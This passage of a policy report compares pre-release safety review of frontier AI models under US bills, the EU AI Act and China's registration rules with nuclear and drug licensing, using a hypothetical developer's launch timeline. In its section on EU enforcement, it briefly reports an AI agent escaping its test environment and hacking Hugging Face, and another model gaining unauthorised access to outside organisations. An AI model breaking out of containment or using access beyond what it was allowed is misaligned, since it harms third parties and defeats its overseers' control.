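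Heron would be offline for 130 days before the secretary had to make a new finding. If the secretary never ruled on the hearing request, the provisional order would lapse on 22 April and Alder could release Heron. The secretary could not restart the 45 days with a second provisional order unless the facts had materially changed.

Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the provisional order lapsed first, courts could never review it on other grounds. A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the 19 days Fable was offline, without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. After a final order, Alder could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have ten days to set a schedule. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

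Alder would still have more protection than Anthropic had in June. The order would have to describe the danger and set criteria for lifting the restrictions. At the hearing, the secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. Alder could also apply to have the order lifted and get an answer within 14 days. But breaching an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could bring up to ten years in prison.

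Section 8 would also limit the informal methods of 2026. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this section, and a developer could sue over any restriction imposed another way. But the limit depends on the stated ground. A later Commerce Secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as the June letter did, and claim that section 8 did not apply. The developer could answer that the section covers any action based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, and the outcome would depend on what officials had recorded as their reasons.

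### State laws on disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, but none requires approval before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish a safety framework, issue a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law also covers safety frameworks and incident reports. In the House, the June draft used California's 15-day deadline, and the FRONTIER Act uses New York's 72 hours. The June draft would also have suspended, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development. The FRONTIER Act would bar states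 from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

### Outlines, a leak and an essay

The furthest-reaching federal proposals are also the least settled. They include the MONITOR Act, which would require approval, and the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined. A separate bill, also called the SAFE AI Act, which Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced in July, deals with AI-generated sexual abuse images.

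Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The framework describes what a law should do, but it is not a bill and has no legal force.

On 16 October, Politico published the confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The model would presumably stay on the market while the government made its case, so the public would bear the risk in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act also uses the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would keep the model off the market while the developer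 made its case, so any delay would fall on the developer. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

In his November essay, Amodei proposes that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A review before public release would not cover this use. If Alder finished Heron on 4 January 2027, its engineers could not use it to build a successor until some time between 5 March and 4 April. The rule would need a definition of "much stronger", and someone with access to the company would have to check that the engineers were waiting.

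### The proposals side by side

The table compares proposals that have at least one known term on timing or power. A dash marks an unconfirmed term. "No special route" means the text creates no court procedure of its own for challenging a reviewer.

| Proposal | Trigger | Days before release | Reviewer | Power over release | Deadline on the reviewer | Court review | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
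|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, Risk Evaluation Act | Deployment of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | No fixed number | Energy Department | Release barred unless the developer takes part in testing | None | No special route | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025 |
| Warner, S. 5061 | Entry into commerce of a model with dangerous capabilities | 21 | NSA | None | None | No special route | At least $100,000 a day, after 7 days to cure | Introduced July 2026 |
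| Warner, Schatz and Kim, Risk Management and Security Act | — | 45 | — | — | — | — | — | Blocked on the Senate floor, 29 September |
| Obernolte and Trahan, June draft | Deployment of a new or substantially changed model | 0; report due by release | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | None | None before release | No special route | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft; FRONTIER Act takes up one part |
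| Obernolte, FRONTIER Act (July text) | For an order, imminent catastrophic risk | 0; report due by release | Commerce Secretary; licensed private verifiers | Stop order | 30 days to decide a hearing; 14 to answer a request to lift the order | Federal court in Washington, after a final order | Up to $10 million a day for breaching an order | Introduced July; revisions proposed November |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Most advanced capabilities | — | In dispute | Power to block | — | Federal court | — | Talks stalled in September |
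| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Internal deployment and release | — | Government evaluators | Power to block | — | — | — | Outline |
| MONITOR Act | Release | — | — | Approval required | — | — | — | Proposed |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | For a block, imminent catastrophic risk | — | Evaluators who need no licence | Block through a court | — | Court decides first | — | Under revision |
| Amodei's essay | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | 60 to 90, before that use | Government or authorised private evaluators | Power to block | — | — | — | No bill text |

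The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Who has to meet a date?

Only the MONITOR Act clearly makes release depend on a government decision. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill could have a similar effect if the Energy Department interpreted "participate" strictly, but it does not require the department to make a decision. Warner's S. 5061 provides only access. The FRONTIER Act, the Thune draft, the SAFE AI outline and Anthropic's draft instead rely on some power to block.

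S. 5061 is the clearest example of a deadline that binds only the developer. The NSA has some reason to act within the 21 days, since a later warning may arrive after the launch. But it does not have to finish its tests, reach a conclusion or tell the developer anything by then. If the NSA is short of staff, a developer can comply by handing over a model that nobody examines. A longer period, such as the 45 days in Warner's other bill, makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

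The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because it gives the secretary no time to examine a model before its public release. Its deadlines protect a developer after the secretary has acted. The private verifiers may know about a new model in advance, and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. However, they work only for very large developers, and their regular reports are not timed to model releases.

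Congress could combine the two designs. Alder would give the NSA access to Heron on 15 February, and the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order before 8 March if the tests revealed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary did nothing, Alder could launch on time. The combined law would still need a deadline for the NSA to send its findings to the secretary, because the tester and the official who could stop the model would work in different departments. Both would also answer to the president, as the Energy Department would under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

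## How do the European Union and China time their checks?

The European Union and China already have binding rules on releasing AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess them and report the results, but developers can release a model without waiting for a response. China requires companies to register public generative AI services with its internet regulator, and in practice they must finish registering before launch.

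### The EU's first notice

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the consolidated text of the notification rule, gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that it will.

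The second trigger can bring the notice forward by months. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, points out that developers plan training runs and set aside computing power in advance. If, on 1 September 2026, Alder settled on a training plan for Heron that would cross the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 September, almost six months before the launch on 8 March 2027.

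Alder could use the notice to argue that Heron, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it of the model. Article 52 sets no deadline for either decision, but Alder would not have to wait for one before releasing Heron, because the decisions determine only which duties apply to the model.

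### The framework and the Model Report

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details what to write and when to send it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta is the best-known developer that had not by May 2026 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

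A signatory sends two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company tests for risks, how much risk it accepts and what safeguards it adds at each level of risk. The Model Report applies the framework to one model and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date for Heron |
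|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | 2 weeks after Alder knows Heron will cross the threshold | 15 September 2026 |
| Confirm the framework | 4 weeks after notifying, and at least 2 weeks before release | 13 October 2026 |
| Give the AI Office the framework | 5 business days after confirming it | 20 October 2026 |
| Complete the full risk assessment | Before release | Before 8 March 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 8 March 2027 |
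| Give it the full report after an interim one | Up to 15 business days later | End of March 2027 |

The last row is an exception for developers that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith. They can launch with an interim report, which still has to justify accepting the risks, and send the rest about three weeks later. The release date itself may also be earlier than the public launch. The Act counts from the first commercial supply in the EU, so if Alder sold early access to European security firms on 8 February, the Model Report would probably be due that day. (The code has separate rules for updated models, and lighter ones for models similar to or safer than an earlier one.)

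None of these steps amounts to permission. Under Commitment 4 of the code, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial edition, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and then decide for themselves whether to go ahead with the model. The framework must describe whether governments influence that decision, and a company could comply by writing that they do not.

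### What can the AI Office stop?

The Act lets the AI Office intervene on its own initiative, in stages. It can demand documents under Article 91. If they are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 93 then lets the Commission require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

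Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access to a model may include the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run. Each access decision sets a deadline for the developer to provide access, but the evaluators have no deadline for finishing their work.

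Article 5 of the same regulation comes closest to giving the Commission power over release. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do so before launch, but besides the risk, it needs an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. Developers get at least 21 days to answer the findings that precede a fine, but Article 5 gives them no such period before an interim order and doesn't limit how long the order can last. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would limit a provisional order to 45 days.

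Whether the Office can use all of this before release is disputed. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported that lawyers argue this puts testing outside the Office's authority. The exemption can't cover everything before launch, because the duty to notify applies during training. Still, a developer that refused to hand over an unreleased model would have a serious argument. It could add that the Act itself never mentions interim measures, and that the Commission cannot give itself a new power through a procedural regulation. The Commission would likely answer that a power to restrict a model's availability includes stopping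 it from becoming available.

### Enforcement since August

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. The regulation on access and interim measures followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered security, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative before the requests.

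Two incidents over the summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Constantin relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

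Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, also urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She could only urge them because the Act sets no official pass mark for the tests. Public accounts of the first four months describe requests and warnings, but no order that held back or withdrew a model.

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, left the rules on notification and evaluation unchanged. It did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

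### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so employees can use a new model before anyone registers it.

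Article 17 sets no time limits and relies on older rules for internet services. Rules from 2018 require a provider to submit its security assessment before the service goes live. Rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms require a provider to register its algorithm within 10 working days after the service starts. The regulator then has 30 working days, or about six weeks, to register a complete file or explain what is missing. Read literally, these texts would let a company launch before it gets its registration number.

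China is stricter in practice. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs a separate registration for generative AI services, which companies complete before opening a service to the public. A company applies to its provincial CAC office, which examines the file and passes it to the national office. The file includes the company's own safety assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. A product that only builds on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

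A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy. It also has numerical pass marks, which the EU code lacks:

- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When it draws 1,000 of them at random, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
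- It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to answer. These include questions about politics and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss China at all.

It is hard to establish how long the CAC's review takes, because its public lists give the date each service was registered but not the date the company applied. Chinese law firms and compliance consultants commonly quote three to six months, though they sell help with the process and have some reason to make it sound slow. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt, after months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, but the government was still writing the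 rules for much of that time, so those five and a half months are weak evidence of how long a normal review takes.

Even the slower estimates are compatible with a busy market, since the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The 30-working-day limit seems to matter less than whether the file is complete, because a company with an incomplete file has to fix it and resubmit. The rules also don't grant automatic approval when a review runs late, so the company has to keep waiting.

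### Who is waiting on release day?

In the EU, Alder's Model Report would be due at the AI Office on 8 March 2027. Alder could launch as soon as it had sent the report, or an interim version if the Office accepted that it was acting in good faith. If Alder were a Chinese company launching a chatbot at home, it could not launch until the CAC had registered the chatbot, even if Alder had done everything asked of it.

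Of the five legal powers, the EU combines a duty to notify and a duty to report with a possible stop order. China requires approval, which its law calls registration. A slow review by the CAC therefore delays a Chinese developer's launch, while Alder can launch in the EU without waiting for the AI Office.

### Too late to stop a release?

The main complaint about the EU system is that the AI Office receives the most useful document too late to act on it before the model's public release. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company can publish its own account first without missing the deadline.

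The Office's supporters can reply that the Office learns about a model months earlier, through the notification, and can start asking questions then. They can also point out that a report written long before launch would describe an unfinished model. This reply is reasonable for hosted models but not for open-weight ones, which nobody can recall after release.

The reply also assumes that the Office's staff have time to ask. Pisonero Hernández reported in June that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With several large developers releasing models every few weeks, a unit of 36 will have to choose which ones to examine before launch.

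### Safety review and censorship

Critics of the Chinese system object that the same review determines what a model may say about politics. The standard's list of risks begins with violations of core socialist values, and the Financial Times reported that officials tested models with questions about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. Loesel and the Cato Institute fear something similar from an American approval body. The standard's pass marks also measure the content of answers, and none measures how much a model would help someone plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, the main concern behind proposals for approval in the United States.

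One reply is that a government could borrow the procedure without the political standard. It could keep the provincial and national stages, the published pass marks and the limit on excessive refusals, and test for dangerous capabilities instead. The Chinese review also covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, so censorship is not its only purpose. But the Hangzhou company's experience weakens this reply, because the company had to guess why it had failed even though the pass marks were published. A regulator that can delay a launch without giving clear reasons can enforce political demands that are not in any standard.

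## What did nuclear licensing reform change, and what carries over to AI?

Since 2019, Congress and the White House have tried to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decide faster. Congress first told it to publish schedules, then in 2024 set dates for some familiar types of reactor. In 2025 President Trump ordered an 18-month limit for every new reactor. By December 2026 the NRC had adopted 18 months as the target for its staff's safety evaluation, but not as a deadline for its final decision.

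The NRC is a useful comparison because a company needs its approval before building or operating a commercial reactor. But some differences between reactors and AI models are reasons for a longer review of AI models, and others are reasons for a shorter one.

### How a reactor gets its licence

A company usually talks to NRC staff before it applies. It can describe an unusual design, find out what evidence the staff will expect, and send in reports on individual topics, such as a new fuel. The NRC's schedules do not cover reports from companies that have not applied, so this stage has no fixed length.

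The company then files its application, and NRC staff accept it for review if it is complete. NRC engineers review the company's analysis of how the reactor could fail, ask the company questions, and set out their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. Other staff assess the plant's environmental effects. Congress made deadlines and page limits for these environmental reviews mandatory in 2023, as the NRC notes. An advisory committee of outside experts examines some safety issues, and opponents can ask for a hearing. The commissioners, appointed by the president, oversee the final decision.

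Some companies apply first for a permit to build and later for a licence to operate, and each application has its own review with an 18-month schedule. Others apply for a combined licence, which covers both building and operating at a single site.

### What Congress changed in 2019 and 2024

The *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act* (U.S. Congress, 2019) required the NRC to set milestone schedules for nearly every type of request an applicant can make, from a new licence to a small change to an existing one. Each schedule ends with the safety evaluation and does not cover later steps. The milestones are target dates, and if the staff miss them, the NRC only has to report the delay.

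Congress went further in the ADVANCE Act, part of *Public Law 118-67* (U.S. Congress, 2024). Section 207 creates a faster procedure for some combined licences. After docketing an application, the NRC has 18 months to finish the safety evaluation and environmental review, two years to finish any hearings, and 25 months to make its final decision.

Few new designs would qualify. The NRC must already have certified the design or licensed a substantially similar one. The site must have hosted a licensed commercial reactor, or be next to a very similar site that did. Applicants under an NRC order to suspend or revoke a licence do not qualify. Congress therefore set the dates for cases where the NRC had already answered many of the hard questions.

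The NRC need only meet these dates "to the maximum extent practicable". If it misses one, its senior manager must tell the commissioners within 30 days. After 90 days, the NRC must send Congress an explanation and a plan for finishing. The Act also shortens the delay that triggers a report on a late milestone under the 2019 law, from 180 days to 90. The Act does not entitle applicants to a licence or a refund when the NRC is late.

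The Act also gave the NRC some means of working faster. It let the chairman hire up to 210 exceptionally qualified specialists outside the normal civil service process and pay bonuses of up to $25,000, including for leading a timely and efficient licensing review. A bonus for timeliness could tempt a manager to close a question early, although staff can also earn one for resolving a novel regulatory issue.

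Congress also changed the NRC's mission, requiring its licensing to be efficient and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC rewrote its mission statement in January 2025 to recognise its role in enabling the technology, while keeping its focus on safety and security.

### The 18-month order

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It directs the NRC to replace its "nonbinding" schedules with fixed deadlines. The NRC would have at most 18 months to make a final decision on building and operating a new reactor "of any type", and at most a year to decide whether an existing one may continue operating. The NRC must also set shorter deadlines where appropriate.

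The order differs from section 207 in when the period starts as well as in its length. The 18 months begin with "the first required step in the regulatory process", which the order does not define, and pause only if the applicant fails to do its part. Suppose a company files for a combined licence on 1 February 2027 and the NRC dockets the application on 1 April. If the application qualifies for section 207, and filing counts as the first required step, the dates are:

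| Source of the date | Period starts | Work to finish | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Act, schedule as revised in 2025 | Docketing | Safety evaluation | 1 October 2028 |
| ADVANCE Act, section 207 | Docketing | Safety evaluation and environmental review | 1 October 2028 |
| ADVANCE Act, section 207 | Docketing | Hearings | 1 April 2029 |
| ADVANCE Act, section 207 | Docketing | Final decision | 1 May 2029 |
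| Executive Order 14300 | First required step | Final decision | 1 August 2028 |

The President's deadline for the whole process would arrive two months before Congress's deadline for the staff's part of it.

The order also relies on a financial penalty. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order caps the total, so the NRC cannot bill for work beyond the cap. The order gives applicants no right that a court could enforce, so a company could not use it to sue over a late decision.

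### Which rules were final by December 2026?

The order required the NRC to propose a complete rewrite of its regulations within nine months and to finish it within 18, by 23 November 2026. The NRC finished parts of the rewrite. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a rule making mandatory hearings more flexible took effect in May, and the rule containing the fee caps on 17 August.

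On 22 October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, as reported in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants can now support a commercial application with test data from reactors built for the Energy Department or the War Department. A week later the NRC finalised a rule that starts contested hearings while the staff are still reviewing the application, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

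The largest rules were still unfinished. In March, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 20 April as the date for proposing the main changes to reactor licensing, but the 553-page proposal (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) did not appear in the Federal Register until 16 July. As of September, the final version was due on 26 February 2027. The NRC expected to finish its new rules on microreactors, environmental reviews and radiation in January and February 2027.

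The NRC has only partly implemented the 18-month limit. It revised its milestone schedules to match the order, effective the day Trump signed it, but the schedules still run from acceptance of the application to the safety evaluation. The NRC says it will set fixed deadlines for final decisions "in a future rulemaking".

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, treats the dates as targets. In *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, he told Murphy (2026) that the agency was challenging itself to meet them but would "take more time" over an application that needed it.

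### How recent applications ran

The clearest success is the licence renewal for the Robinson plant in South Carolina. The NRC (2026) completed the review within the order's one-year limit, faster than any of its previous renewal reviews. Robinson is an old plant with a long record, so its review shows little about how quickly the NRC can assess a new design.

TerraPower's application is a harder test. The company applied in March 2024 for a permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and the NRC docketed the application in May. The staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, about 18 months after docketing and 20 months after filing. That was in line with the revised schedule, but if the order's 18-month limit ran from filing, the NRC would have missed it even before the commissioners decided. The NRC had issued the permit by May 2026, and TerraPower still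 needs a separate licence to operate the reactor.

These cases suggest that the NRC can work faster than it did when approvals took several years. They can't show how faster review affects accidents, because Robinson was running before its renewal and TerraPower has permission only to build. Serious reactor accidents are also so rare that a real change in their frequency could take decades to detect.

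### The case for firm dates

Trump's order presents slow licensing as a danger in itself. When a reactor isn't built, the electricity may come instead from fuels whose pollution harms people's health. The order also objects to hourly billing, which it says produces "prolonged timelines that maximize fees".

Developers have a more direct interest in licensing reform. Oklo, a reactor company backed by Sam Altman, expected the ADVANCE Act's 25-month deadline to help when it applied for later copies of its first plant. Utility Dive reports that Oklo also thought the Act's fee changes could halve its hourly licensing costs. A known decision date helps a reactor company raise money and order parts, even if the date is not especially early.

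In the order, Trump also complains that reviews had grown out of proportion to the risk. The NRC bases its radiation rules on a model in which every dose, however small, adds some risk of harm. Trump considers the model unscientific because it leads the NRC to require protection against doses below natural background levels. If he is right, a deadline would mainly cut work of little value. But the science behind the model is disputed, and a deadline cannot resolve that dispute.

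The order's historical figures are weaker evidence. It compares the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the only two authorised by the NRC since then that have entered commercial operation, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. The NRC licensed these two in 2012, about four years after their owners applied, and they began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Construction took far longer than the review. Companies also abandoned several other reactors after the NRC had licensed them, and it isn't clear that a faster review would have prevented this.

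### The case against

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the NRC staff could only have finished the TerraPower evaluation so quickly by skipping unresolved safety issues or leaving them for the operating licence. The main objection to fixed deadlines is that regulators meet them by dropping questions they would otherwise have asked.

The NRC can still act on a question it postpones, because TerraPower cannot run its reactor until the NRC grants the second licence, which it can refuse. By then, however, the company will have spent billions of dollars on the plant. Trump's order also tells the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction is underway. If the NRC does so, it could find postponed questions harder to act on.

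Lyman had earlier worried that the ADVANCE Act could create conflict between the NRC's commissioners and their staff. Utility Dive reports that he pointed to Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. The commissioners had ordered the staff to remove or clarify some requirements in the draft, which delayed the rules by about six months. The NRC still finished Part 53 in March 2026, nearly two years before Congress's deadline, so the example does not show that pressure for speed generally causes delay. Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, objected to the Act more broadly, calling it a danger to the environment and security and a waste of resources better spent on sustainable energy.

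The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in its September 2026 security report that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the NRC must now submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this and said that the NRC still makes its own decisions. Trump had also dismissed a commissioner in 2025. A regulator could have ample time for reviews and still lose its independence in these ways, so short deadlines and lost independence need separate remedies.

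### A fixed design and a changing model

A reactor applicant asks the NRC to judge a particular design. If the company later wants to change what the NRC has licensed, it usually applies for an amendment, and most reactor amendments have their own 12-month schedule.

An AI developer can produce a new checkpoint every week. Suppose Alder gives a government reviewer 30 days with its model Heron, then replaces the model on day 20. If the deadline stayed fixed, the testers would have ten days to review a version they had never seen, and some of their earlier results might no longer apply. Alder could therefore reduce the time testers have with the latest version by continuing to improve it.

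This difference is a reason for a looser deadline unless the developer freezes the version under review. Section 207 has a similar condition, since its deadlines apply only to designs the NRC already knows well. Few new frontier models would be that familiar to a regulator, so a law that closely copied section 207 would give most of them no fast track.

### Decades of records or a few months

Robinson has operated since the early 1970s, so its reviewers had half a century of inspections, repairs and equipment failures to study. Alder may have only a few months of internal use to report when it releases Heron.

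Evidence from earlier models is of limited help in reviewing a new one. The NRC's new rule on government test data lets a company reuse results from a demonstration reactor, but the company must identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A similar rule for AI would let Alder reuse tests of Heron's predecessor. Reviewers would then have to concentrate on Heron's new capabilities, which may be most of what worries them.

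The shortage of experience is therefore a reason for a looser deadline, but more weeks in a test environment cannot reproduce what millions of users will try. A limited release to chosen customers would provide some of that evidence, so extra time would be more useful if reviewers could study such a release before the general one.

Nuclear policy is inconsistent about whether unfamiliar designs should get the fastest reviews. Congress reserved its fastest schedule for familiar designs, but Trump's 18-month deadline applies to reactors of any type, including sodium-cooled ones like TerraPower's, which have little commercial history in the United States. Anyone who cites nuclear reform as a precedent for AI has to choose between these two approaches.

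### Settled standards and unsettled tests

NRC staff check an application against published regulations. They may disagree with the company about whether its evidence is good enough, but both sides can read what the evidence has to prove. Reviewers of a frontier model often have no published standard to apply, as with GPT-5.6.

On balance, unsettled tests are a reason to set firmer deadlines for AI reviews. Without a standard, a review has no natural end, because the tester can always try one more prompt and the developer has no requirement that it can show it has met. Some reviewers do need more time, especially if they must design a new test for an unfamiliar ability. A reviewer that finds nothing in 30 days should report what it tried and avoid certifying the model as safe.

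The contrast with reactors has also weakened. The NRC is changing its rules on radiation, siting and environmental review while trying to meet faster schedules, so some applicants face standards that could change before they get a decision.

### Can the reviewer correct a mistake?

If the NRC overlooks a flaw when reviewing an application, it can still catch the flaw later. Inspectors visit the site during construction, which takes years, and the NRC can order an operating plant to shut down. None of this would undo a serious accident, but an error made under deadline pressure does not usually put the public at risk on the day of the decision.

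A model can reach millions of people on the day of approval. The developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos, but it cannot recall open or stolen weights.

Open-weight models can be copied after release, so the review may be the last effective check on them, which is a reason for a looser deadline. The deadline for hosted models can be firmer if an official keeps monitoring them after release and has the power to issue a stop order. Without that monitoring and power, a firm deadline would copy the speed of nuclear licensing but not the inspections that make its errors easier to correct.

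### Eighteen months and 30 days

The harm from delay is the strongest reason for a firm deadline on AI reviews. The NRC normally licenses a new reactor for 40 years, so an 18-month review lasts less than 4 percent as long as the license. If Heron stays at the frontier for six months, the same proportion would allow a review of about a week. A 30-day review would take up a sixth of that period, and an 18-month review would finish after customers had moved on to newer models.

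That calculation counts Alder's losses but not the harm a bad decision could do. Testing whether Heron can help build a biological weapon takes just as long even if a rival will release a better model in the summer. The difference in pace is therefore a reason for an early, firm deadline, but it cannot show how much time the review needs to find problems.

The penalties for lateness would also need to change. A report to Congress after a 90-day delay may embarrass the NRC while a reactor application is still pending. If a 30-day AI review ran 90 days late, the developer would lose half of Heron's time at the frontier before anyone had to explain the delay. Fee caps work only if the reviewer bills applicants for its time.

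Congress set separate dates for the staff's work, the hearings and the decision, and that approach is easier to transfer to AI. If a 30-day review of Heron started on 6 February 2027 and followed the proportions in section 207, the testers would finish by about 28 February, Alder and others would have a week to dispute the findings, and the decision would be due on 8 March. The official responsible would have one day to weigh the dispute, whereas the NRC has a month. An AI law could use the same stages, but it would have to give the last one more than its proportional share.

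## Do fixed deadlines make safety reviews worse?

Drug regulators and patent offices decide enough applications for researchers to test whether deadlines make reviewers miss problems, but nuclear licensing has too few cases. Several studies found that drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, but other researchers, including economists at the agency, dispute the link. The patent evidence is firmer. Examiners with less time per application grant more patents, and some of the additional patents appear to be weak.

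### The drug-review bargain of 1992

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers but also made it partly dependent on the industry's money. In return, the FDA agreed to decide 90 percent of applications by set dates. The goal was 12 months for standard drugs, cut to ten after 1997, and six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement or treat a disease with no satisfactory therapy.

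The FDA's goals are still ten and six months. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it now counts the time from the end of a 60-day filing stage, so a decision is due about 12 or eight months after the company applies.

No law requires the FDA to meet these goal dates (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). But missing too many could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). This risk puts more pressure on staff than the NRC's milestones do.

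Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The FDA's drug centre also grew, from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so the goal dates probably account for only part of the drop.

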